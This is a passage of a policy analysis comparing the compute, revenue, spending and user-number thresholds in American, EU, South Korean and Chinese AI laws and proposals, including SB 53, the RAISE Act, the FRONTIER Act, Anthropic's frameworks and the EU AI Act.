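SB 53 counts all the revenue of a company and its affiliates, whether or not it comes from AI. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written while the bill was before the legislature, points out that about 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. Any of them would take on the full set of duties by training one model with more than 10^26 operations, while a specialist AI lab with the same model and $400 million in sales would not.

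In practice, this is a problem for fewer than 9,100 companies. The post acknowledges that nearly all of them will license a model from someone else because building one is expensive, and it interprets the law as not covering such customers, even if they adapt the model. A reader disputed that interpretation. The law counts the computing used for the original training run together with later fine-tuning, so the reader asked why a company that fine-tunes a frontier model wouldn't inherit the original total. The text refers to modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", which leaves some room for the reader's interpretation.

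The post also reports a more general objection, which it attributes to economists without citing studies. When two firms do the same regulated work and only one pays for compliance, customers and investors have a reason unrelated to quality or safety to prefer the exempt firm. A growing firm also has a reason to stay just below the threshold, because the next dollar of revenue would bring all the extra duties at once; the post gives France's fifty-employee rule as an example. A large company can also avoid the duties by hiring a small, exempt firm to do the regulated work.

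The reply is that identical rules aren't neutral either, because many compliance costs are fixed. If writing the reports and employing the people who check them costs $5 million a year, that is 10 percent of revenue for a firm with $50 million in sales and 0.1 percent for a firm with $5 billion. As the post acknowledges, a law without an exemption could protect the largest companies from competition.

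The exemption is harder to defend as safety policy. SB 53 addresses catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model's ability to help cause one does not depend on its developer's sales. The post seems right to call the exemption coalition-building by Wiener. Legislators came close to admitting this in the bill's findings, where they acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risk in the future and that California may then need another law.

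### New York takes California's numbers

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, with thresholds similar to those in SB 1047. According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models made from them by knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The act applied only to developers that had spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and more than $100 million on all their frontier models together. The $5 million threshold would have mattered mainly for distilled models, since other frontier models had to cost more than $100 million to be covered.

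These tests covered a developer only once it had spent enough on computing, regardless of revenue, whether it was a rich company or a laboratory with no sales. Spending on computing is closer to the bill's subject than company-wide revenue is, although a developer that uses its own chips has some freedom in how it prices them.

Governor Kathy Hochul then had until the end of the year to act. New York governors can sign a bill on condition that the legislature later amends it, which is called a chapter amendment. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless its whole text was replaced with California's law. She and the sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, agreed on a text that took most of its wording from California's law but kept some of New York's provisions, including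 a 72-hour deadline for reporting accidents. Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026.

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals and replaces the original article, dropping its cost tests and distillation clause. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a large frontier developer as one whose revenue, together with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

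In California, the $500 million figure was a concession to unnamed opponents of SB 53. New York adopted it as part of a package because Hochul wanted the two states' laws to match. That is a decent reason to copy a number, since companies save money when two states use the same definitions, but it doesn't show that the number was right. Any mistake in California's threshold now applies in both states.

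The amended law contains neither a requirement for yearly outside audits nor a section protecting whistleblowers, but commentators disagree about when these were removed. Cooley wrote that the amendments dropped them. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, wrote that legislators had already removed both before the bill passed. The numbering of the drafts supports MultiState's account. The amendment repeals the article proposed in the "B" print of the bill, whereas the California committee, which also reported that RAISE required audits, linked to the earlier "A" print.

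New York added two provisions that affect particular organisations. The first requires large frontier developers to share the cost of the office that supervises them. Because so few companies pay, each exemption raises the bill for the rest. The second exempts by name the Empire AI consortium, a public-private research partnership that the state funds. This is the clearest case of tailoring in any of these texts, but it is fairly harmless because it is obvious whom the clause is for.

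### From one federal tier to three

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Mollenkamp's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reports that it defined large frontier developers as those with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, the same figure the state laws used. The draft would have blocked states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, so keeping their definition would have made the switch to federal rules simpler.

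Seven weeks later the sponsors had changed their minds about the money tests. On 23 July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, described as drawn from the June draft. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps 10^26 as the entry point and adds two higher tiers:

- A large frontier developer has had more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI-related development spending over the previous 36 months.
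- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period.

A company falls in a tier only if it meets both of that tier's tests, and both tiers count affiliates. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out the duties. Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model and report serious accidents. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow the framework. Very large developers must also hire a licensed outside body to judge whether their safety measures are good enough.

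The bill's thresholds are totals over three years, so they look higher next to the state laws' thresholds than they are. Its revenue threshold of $50 million over three years is about $17 million a year, roughly a thirtieth of California's. The spending test now mostly determines which companies the bill covers, and the low revenue test mainly exempts laboratories that sell almost nothing.

The new tests fix two faults in SB 53. Cedar, the invented start-up with $80 million in yearly sales and a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, has only light duties in California. Its sales over three years would total $240 million, so the FRONTIER Act would treat it as a large frontier developer only if it had spent $1 billion on AI in that time. A big retailer that trained one frontier model as an experiment would have the full duties in California but only the basic ones under the federal bill,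 unless its AI spending reached $1 billion.

Under these tests, a laboratory that spent $5 billion in three years and had $40 million in revenue would still have only the basic duties, although its models might be as capable as anyone's. Since the bill is about catastrophic risk, it is hard to see why further duties should depend on revenue at all when a company has spent billions. The drafters may have wanted to spare research laboratories that have not yet released a product, but outsiders know least about the work of these companies.

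The definition of spending covers money spent on developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating artificial intelligence, however a company treats it in its accounts. The spending need not relate to frontier models, so a carmaker's work on self-driving would count if the carmaker also trained a model above 10^26. The definition doesn't mention the cost of running finished models for customers, which can be very large. Companies and regulators would have to distinguish computers used for training from those used to serve customers, which are often in the same buildings.

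The FRONTIER Act's affiliate clause refers only to control through an intermediary, while New York's law covers companies that control one another "directly or indirectly". Read literally, the FRONTIER Act's clause misses a parent that owns its AI subsidiary directly, which is the most obvious case for counting affiliates together. This looks like a drafting mistake, and a court might well interpret the clause to include direct control, but it would be easy to correct before a vote.

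The sponsors have said little about why they changed the numbers. They released the June draft to collect comments, and NetChoice, a technology trade group, complained of an "aggressive auditing regime", as Mollenkamp reported. The June draft required every company above $500 million in revenue to hire a licensed outside reviewer, while the July bill requires this only of the top tier. The change fits NetChoice's complaint, but timing alone doesn't show that NetChoice caused it. The sponsors may have decided that there were too few qualified reviewers.

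Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor of a bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI, said the bill focused only on "the handful of companies" developing the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). This is much weaker evidence that the bill was tailored to particular companies than the French deputies' remarks about Leboncoin or Criteo, because Franklin named no company to include or exempt.

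The bill, H.R. 9925, would replace state laws on the subjects it covers. Trahan's office lists SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the "closely related" state laws it is aimed at. If Congress passed it, its spending tests would set a federal threshold and displace the $500 million threshold in California and New York. The Commerce Department could later raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. In late August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was still pressing for a committee vote in September and wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

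### The case for regulating companies

The FRONTIER Act's spending tests resemble a threshold that Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025, which was based on how much a company spends on AI research. Ball is a policy writer who worked on AI in the Trump White House that year, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale.

Even if compute were a perfect guide to what a model can do, a rule that applies to one model when it is released would be poorly suited to many of the dangers, because they come from how a company behaves. Research secrets may be stolen, a company may use a model internally in risky ways, and managers may ignore an engineer's warning.

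Models are also awkward to regulate one at a time. A developer may train a large model, use it to produce data for several smaller ones, and combine them in a product that it updates every few weeks. Lawyers can argue about which of these is the covered model and when a new version begins, but the company is easier to identify. Bank supervisors similarly examine a bank's controls and reserves without approving each loan.

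The main objection to a test based on company size, which the trade groups raised about SB 53, is that it could miss a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach works well if the greatest dangers appear first at the companies that spend the most, as they usually have so far, but badly if a small firm can soon copy a dangerous ability at a fraction of the cost. In that case lawmakers have to choose between a low threshold that burdens many harmless firms and a high one that only delays the problem.

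No American law has fully adopted Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea. SB 53, RAISE and the FRONTIER Act all look first for a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, then apply a test to the company. A firm that spent $20 billion on AI without training a model that large would have no obligations under any of them, but Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording would cover it. Their threshold of $1 billion a year is three times the yearly rate in the FRONTIER Act's large tier. The laws do borrow some of the substance of their proposal. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to assess the risks of using their own models internally.

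### Anthropic's lower number

Anthropic's second proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework* of June (Anthropic, 2026), lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 operations. It recommends covering developers that train models above that threshold and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The $500 million figure would rise with inflation.

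The proposal differs from the state laws in that its compute threshold is ten times lower, it counts only revenue from AI, and a company can qualify through spending alone. Of the five invented firms, it would cover Birch. It would also cover Dogwood, the efficient developer with a 4 × 10^25 model, if more than $500 million of Dogwood's $600 million in revenue came from AI, and Cedar if Cedar spent over $1 billion a year. California's heavier tier does not cover Dogwood or Cedar, two of the three risky firms in the example.

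Anthropic has an obvious interest in a lower compute threshold, because its leading models are already far above 10^25 operations. Lowering the threshold would not add to Anthropic's own duties, but it might subject a competitor to the law. The financial thresholds limit that effect because they exempt almost every company small enough for compliance to be a burden.

In October, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates attacked it at once. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He objected that outside evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves, and that the government would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a dangerous model. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described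 Anthropic as on the defensive.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, objected that the bill would cover too many companies. He wrote on 17 October that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reprinted part of the post and explained that the dispute was over a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. On 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for federal legislation, Sacks said that 10^25 was about 100 times below the leading models and would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

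Whether he is right about start-ups depends almost entirely on the money tests. Without them, his warning is sound, since a 10^25 run costs only about $7 million in chips at Heim and Koessler's prices, and less each year. Plenty of start-ups can raise that much. Under the June framework's tests, a start-up that trained such a model would be covered only if it also earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion on research. Very few would meet either test, and cheaper computing would not bring in the rest over time, because it does not raise a firm's revenue.

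The evidence that the leaked draft kept those tests is indirect. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, calling the draft "a translation of those ideas into legislative language", meaning the ideas in the June framework. A faithful translation would include the money tests, which are part of the framework's definition of a covered developer. But Cimino also said the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, and a bill can keep a money test for its main duties while imposing lighter duties on every developer above the compute figure, as SB 53 does. If the draft did that at 10^25, Sacks would be partly right, though the burden on start-ups would be much smaller than he implied.

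Sacks's point about the frontier is stronger. A threshold a hundredth of the size of the leading models doesn't single them out. Anthropic justifies its scope by how much training a potentially dangerous model needs, and adds that this amount may fall. Compute is better suited to identifying the leading models, as Sacks wants, than to marking a level of danger, as Anthropic wants. Anthropic's framework suggests that lawmakers may eventually need a threshold based on capabilities instead.

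### What the other companies wanted

OpenAI, Meta, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic asked for amendments, then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Their main objections were not to the size of the threshold. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, and that separate state laws would slow the industry down. Meta, which releases many of its models for anyone to download and modify, objected to being responsible for what others did with them. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI start-ups, argued that governments should not regulate the development of models at all, since they could punish harmful uses instead. A company with that view will prefer a high threshold to a low one, but it will object to any threshold.

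In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or agreed to federal testing. That would have reduced the burden on covered developers without changing who was covered. Google and Meta, two of the largest developers, belong to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, one of the trade groups that told the committee to drop the size test. The association wanted smaller developers covered too, though membership doesn't prove that either company asked for this.

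### The texts side by side

| Text | Date and status | Coverage threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023; revoked January 2025 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | 10^26 and training cost above $100 million |
| Anthropic's first proposal | July 2025 | Revenue around $100 million a year, or research or capital spending around $1 billion |
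| California SB 53, committee version | July 2025 | 10^26 and revenue above $100 million |
| California SB 53, final version | In force since January 2026 | 10^26; heavier duties if revenue with affiliates exceeds $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act, original | Signed December 2025; replaced | 10^26 and compute cost above $100 million, or distilled from such a model; developer's total compute cost above $100 million |
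| New York RAISE Act, amended | Signed March 2026; takes effect January 2027 | Same as SB 53's final version |
| Illinois SB 315 | State law that the FRONTIER Act would override | Frontier developers; Trahan's office groups it with SB 53 and RAISE |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Heavier duties if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Anthropic's second proposal | June 2026 | 10^25, and either AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion a year |
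| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Introduced July 2026 | 10^26; large tier at revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion; very large tier at above $5 billion and at least $10 billion; all over 36 months |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | October 2026 | 10^25, with the June money tests if Cimino's description is accurate |

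## Thresholds in European and Asian AI law, and thresholds based on user numbers

The recent American laws start at 10^26 operations and then use revenue or spending to decide which companies have heavier duties. The EU AI Act starts at 10^25 and has no revenue or spending test, so a laboratory with almost no sales can fall into the same class as Google. South Korea uses 10^26 for safety duties, but applies revenue and user tests to foreign companies. Regulators in China, California and the EU also use thresholds based on user numbers, and each counts users differently.

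### How Article 51 works

The EU AI Act has rules for "general-purpose" models, which can do many kinds of task, and stricter rules for those with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause across the EU. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce their risks, report serious accidents and protect them from theft. Under *Article 51*, a model counts as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

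The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training uses more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that it will, which can happen before training starts. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) reasons that developers should estimate the total before the main run because they reserve their chips in advance. If the estimate is below 10^25, they must keep checking, because later training of the same model also counts.

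A developer can argue in its notification that its model poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold, but it must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast test results. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the heavier duties apply from the moment the model passes the threshold and end only if the argument succeeds, when the developer learns of the decision. A developer therefore cannot postpone the duties by filing a weak objection.

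The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The compute figure stays at 10^25 until the Commission changes it, but the standard in this definition rises as the best models improve. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations was among the strongest in late 2023 and would probably be far behind in late 2026. Its developer could argue that it no longer matches the leaders, without having to prove that it is harmless. Rebuttals can therefore exempt some outdated models that the fixed threshold still captures, though only one at a time.

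The Commission can designate models that the threshold misses, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the model's test results, autonomy and access to tools, and its number of registered end users. Under the annex, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model is also presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once its developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

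The presumption about business users is weaker than the compute presumption because it settles only one criterion, and the Commission still has to decide whether to designate the model. Elm, the invented app company with 50 million users and a model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations, would have none of the heavier duties until the Commission designated its model. The presumption also counts only registered users, and a company that lets anyone download its model may have none, however many firms run it.

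A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but the European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to give reasons that have arisen since the decision.

The Commission also uses a lower, indicative threshold of 10^23 operations to identify general-purpose models. The model must also generate language, or turn text into images or video. A chess program trained with 10^24 operations does not count as general-purpose because it does one narrow task.

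The Commission had proposed 10^22 in its consultation. It raised the number because several of its own examples below 10^23 came from universities and non-profit research groups, which it did not think the law should cover. Officials therefore chose the threshold by looking at who was above it. They explained their reason in a footnote, while France gave no such explanation for its €25 million tax threshold.

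### User numbers in the 2023 drafts

The negotiators came close to regulating AI models by their number of users. On 17 October 2023 Spain, which then chaired the Council of member governments, circulated a paper for the coming talks with Parliament and the Commission, as Euractiv reported. Hub France IA (2024), a French AI association, described its three tiers:

- All foundation models, the large models on which companies build products, would have some transparency duties.
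- "Very capable" foundation models, identified by compute, would have additional duties.
- Widely used general-purpose systems, identified by their number of registered business or retail users, would also have special duties.

The association's statement made the common mistake of giving the compute measure in operations per second.

The Decoder reported a threshold of 45 million users, the same number as in the Digital Markets Act, along with the objection that smaller services could be just as risky. The objection is convincing for dangers such as help with a cyberattack, where a single user may be enough, but weaker for dangers that grow with the number of users, such as false information about an election.

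EU negotiators seemed close to agreeing on tiered rules for foundation models at their meeting on 24 October, according to DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update* (2023). Parliament had dropped its plan for uniform rules on all foundation models to move towards a deal. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) observed that the stricter duties would mainly affect leading providers, most of which were not European.

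France, Germany and Italy then opposed the tiers. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation", as quoted by Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre, with minimal requirements. Spain tried to save the plan with a draft that set one threshold for users and another for training data, according to Brussels Signal's *Spain working to rescue EU AI regulation amid French revolt* (2023). Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported that a technical meeting on 27 November made no progress on foundation models. The final round of negotiations was due on 6 December.

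Press reports at the time attributed much of the French and German resistance to two start-ups, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. Mistral had particularly good access because one of its advisers, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister. The company wanted the law to regulate what people did with AI and leave the underlying models mostly alone. Stanford CRFM wrote that Mistral had "loudly raised concerns" about the burden of complying.

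Shortly before the deal on the AI Act, a compromise proposal in a note by the Council of the EU (2023) still used two thresholds to identify models with systemic risk: the compute used in training and the number of business users. In the final Act, only compute raises the presumption of high-impact capabilities. The business-user threshold moved to Annex XIII, where it has no effect unless the Commission decides to use it.

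Moving the figure helped companies with many customers and fairly small models. It didn't help OpenAI, because GPT-4 was over the compute threshold anyway. A start-up that sold an efficient model to thousands of businesses would have gained whether it was European or American, and the drafts don't show who asked for the change.

### Whether the negotiators chose 10^25 to spare European firms

Officials knew which companies the threshold would cover first. The Commission's question-and-answer page on the December 2023 agreement identified the models above 10^25 as OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, both made by American companies. Google had announced Gemini on 6 December, the day the final round of negotiations began.

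The European companies were far below the 10^25 threshold. Mistral's main released model that autumn had about 7 billion parameters. By the 6 × N × D formula, Mistral would have needed to train it on some 240 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, about 15 times as many as Meta later used for Llama 3.1 405B. Aleph Alpha's largest model had 70 billion parameters and would have needed about 24 trillion tokens, far more than developers normally used at the time.

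This distance weakens the accusation of tailoring. A threshold of 10^24 would probably have exempted both companies' existing models too, so the negotiators did not need to go as high as 10^25 to protect them. They may have wanted to leave room for the companies' next models, but that protection could not have lasted long, because Mistral was raising money to build bigger ones.

The governments' behaviour is also hard to reconcile with the accusation. France, Germany and Italy kept opposing the tiers after commentators had pointed out that the tiers would mainly affect foreign companies. If the three governments had thought the compute threshold would protect Mistral, they should have welcomed it. Their opposition makes more sense if they expected Mistral to eventually exceed any threshold the negotiators were likely to choose.

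The Act's partial exemption for free and open-source models, which removes some paperwork for their developers, is a more plausible favour to Mistral. The exemption suited Mistral well because it was then releasing its models openly, but it also suited many academic and volunteer projects. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

Mistral probably crossed the 10^25 threshold within eight months of the deal. In July 2024, about a week before the Act came into force, it released Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters. That model passed the threshold if Mistral trained it on more than about 13.6 trillion tokens. Mistral did not publish the number, but Meta used 15.6 trillion for the Llama model it released the same week.

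More recent evidence also suggests, but does not prove, that Mistral belongs in the heavier class. Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance website, lists Mistral among the developers with models above 10^25, based on its reading of April 2026 data from the research group Epoch AI. Mistral has also signed the Commission's code of practice, which includes a chapter on systemic risk.

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. By then Mistral had probably been above the threshold for a year, so the threshold seems to have benefited it very little. A separate rule gives developers until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance, which helps Mistral Large 2 and older American models equally. Aleph Alpha stayed below the threshold, but mainly because in 2024 it gave up competing to build the largest models.

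The dated record shows that officials knew the threshold would initially cover American companies, which may have made the threshold easier for European governments to accept. The record does not show that anyone chose 10^25 for that reason. No negotiator is on record linking the number to a European firm the way Paul Midy linked his tax threshold to French ones.

### Changing someone else's model

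Many companies, especially in Europe, adapt models that others have built. If every adaptation made a company a provider, thousands of firms would have duties under the Act. The Commission's guidelines treat a company as the provider of a modified model only if it used more than a third as much compute to modify the model as the original developer used to train it.

Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, so a company could use up to a third of that, about 1.27 × 10^25, to modify it without becoming a provider. A new model trained with that much compute would fall in the systemic-risk class. At Heim and Koessler's chip prices, the modification would cost about $9 million, close to the fixed $10 million that California's SB 1047 would have allowed. For a larger original trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, a third would cost about $117 million at the same prices, while SB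 1047's limit would have stayed at $10 million.

If a company cannot find out or estimate how much compute went into the original model, the guidelines substitute 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and 10^23 for other general-purpose models, according to the law firm Freshfields. The company may then use only a third of that figure. For a large model, this limit is much stricter than one based on the actual compute. A company that could not estimate the compute used to train Meta's Llama could use only 3.3 × 10^24 operations on it, about a quarter of what a competitor that knew the figure could use. Original developers can therefore affect their customers' legal position by keeping their compute figures secret.

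When a company makes a large enough modification to another developer's model, the FAQ requires it to document only the changes and the new training data. Under the guidelines, a model that its own developer changes after the main training run is still legally the same model, however large the changes. The compute used for those changes is added to the model's total, even if the developer gives the update a new name.

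The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them unless the EU's Court of Justice rejects the one-third rule.

### Enforcement without a public list

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. According to its AI Act Service Desk, it can now demand information, test models, require safety measures, have a model withdrawn and fine a company up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover. Before then it could only hold what it calls technical compliance dialogues, which it still prefers as a starting point.

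Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not seem to have published the list or announced any designation under Annex XIII. Outsiders therefore have to infer from compute estimates and companies' conduct which companies are covered.

The Commission must have at least a working list of companies with systemic-risk models. On 24 August, its AI Office sent formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for those with systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Officials had to sort the companies before they could decide which ones to ask the extra questions.

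Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received requests, but she would not name them. She told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission had left out some companies because it was already in close contact with them. A company that received no request in August is therefore not necessarily below the threshold. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules.

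The companies a law covers can also differ from those that comply with it. Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data, wherever it is based. AIAL, a research group in Dublin, searched for these summaries and reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that it had found only one from a Chinese developer, MiniMax, and none from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu or Tencent. Mistral and Anthropic had each published separate summaries for several of their models. If this continues, the rules will burden Mistral, the European company that supposedly escaped them, more than several Chinese competitors.

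### South Korea's two sets of thresholds

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its decree sets a compute threshold of 10^26 operations for safety duties, which include assessing a system's risks and monitoring accidents. The duties apply only if the system also uses the most advanced technology of its time and its risks could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. Unlike Europe's designation power, which can extend coverage, these extra conditions can only narrow it.

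When the law took effect, Korean officials reportedly said that no model, Korean or foreign, met all the conditions, although outside estimates already put a few American models above 10^26. The largest Korean models were well below that. The threshold therefore doesn't affect Korean developers for now, but this is weak evidence of intent, because 10^26 was already the standard American threshold.

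The decree has separate thresholds for foreign companies that offer AI services in South Korea without an address or office there. Such a company must appoint a local representative, whom the government can hold to the company's duties, if it meets any one of these tests:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $680 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.8 million) in the previous year
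- an average of at least 1 million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the previous year

Yonhap, the Korean news agency, reported in January 2026 that OpenAI and Google met the criteria. Microsoft, Meta and many companies outside the technology industry would also meet the revenue threshold, but most of them fall outside the criteria because they either offer no AI service in South Korea or already have an office there. The total-revenue test, like the one in SB 53, counts sales unrelated to AI.

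Only foreign companies must appoint a representative because officials can already deliver an order to a Korean firm at its head office, although the rule looks discriminatory. The burden is also light. The maximum fine for failing to appoint a representative is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

### What counts as a user

Thresholds based on users look simpler than compute thresholds, but each law has its own idea of a user.

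| Rule | Threshold | Whom it counts | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | 10,000 | Registered business users in the EU | A presumption of market impact, which the Commission may use to designate a model |
| South Korea's decree | 1 million | Daily users in the country, averaged over three months | A foreign company needs a local representative |
| China's draft rules on companion AI, December 2025 | 1 million, or 100,000 | Registered users, or monthly active users | A safety assessment and a report to the authorities |
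| California's AI Transparency Act | More than 1 million | Monthly visitors or users | Labels in AI-made images, video and sound, and a free detection tool |
| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million | Monthly active users in the EU, averaged over six months | Risk assessments, audits and access to data for researchers |

The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, drafted its rules for services that imitate a human personality and form emotional ties with their users. A service would need the assessment if it reached either of the two figures. Registered users can accumulate for years after people lose interest, so a briefly popular app could have a million accounts but few active users and still need the assessment. The monthly figure covers a new app that people use heavily before it has many accounts. Both figures are low for China, so the draft would apply to many companies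 besides the country's largest technology firms.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to complete a safety assessment and registration. The rules set no numerical threshold for this requirement.

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024, and a later law postponed its start to August 2026. It applies to producers of generative AI systems that have more than a million monthly visitors or users and are publicly accessible in the state. Read literally, the act counts people anywhere in the world, so it would cover a French image generator with 990,000 users in Europe and 20,000 in California. Visitors also include people who open the site without creating an account.

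Suppose a company runs a chatbot with 3 million registered accounts. In a normal month, 900,000 account holders use it, along with 300,000 people who don't log in. It averages 150,000 users a day. California's law would cover the company because all 1.2 million monthly users count, but would not if only account holders counted. If all the users were in China and the chatbot was a companion service, it would be well above both figures in the Chinese draft. If they were all in South Korea, it would have less than a sixth of the daily users the user test requires.

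The operator usually counts its own users and has some choice in how to do it. One person with a phone and a laptop may count as two visitors, and a family sharing an account counts as one user. For a company near the threshold, these details matter as much as the choice of which training operations to include in a compute total.

### ChatGPT and the 45 million threshold

ChatGPT is the best-known AI service to pass a user threshold. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online content, places extra duties on very large platforms and search engines, those averaging at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU. Search engines must publish their user numbers at least every six months, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains.

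An active user of a search engine is someone who has submitted a query and seen results from the web, so OpenAI publishes a figure for ChatGPT's search feature alone. Search Engine Land reported that this figure was 41.3 million for the six months ending in March 2025, up from 11.2 million and just below the threshold. The next figure was 120.4 million, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*, so OpenAI does not seem to have been holding the number down.

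A six-month average understates the current size of a fast-growing service. If a service grows steadily from 30 million users in the first month to 60 million in the sixth, its average is exactly 45 million, though it has had more users than that for three months. Since ChatGPT search was growing much faster, it had probably passed 45 million monthly users by March 2025, even though its average had not.

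OpenAI published the 120.4 million figure in October 2025, but the Commission still had to decide whether the law covers services like ChatGPT. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission would have to analyse language models "case-by-case", The News reported in *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT search had about 159.1 million users in the next count, which covered the six months to March 2026, according to Search Engine Journal.

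The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, according to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. That deadline falls nearly two years after ChatGPT search probably first had 45 million users in a month, and most of the delay came from deciding how to classify ChatGPT.

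The legal category affected ChatGPT's coverage under the DSA more than the exact user threshold did. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that search users are "only a slice" of ChatGPT's EU users. If the law had counted everyone who chatted with it, ChatGPT would almost certainly have passed the threshold of 45 million earlier. A companion chatbot that never searches the web would not be a search engine even with 100 million European users, though it might count as a platform if it let users publish material to one another.

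Counting only search users does not necessarily limit the duties to search. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and according to Vermeulen and Lemoine, its decision does not appear to separate the service's functions. OpenAI must assess risks from the service and its "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could be one of these. If the Commission agrees, the law will also cover ordinary conversations. They also think a designation under the Digital Markets Act is now less far-fetched, though OpenAI would have to meet that act's separate thresholds.

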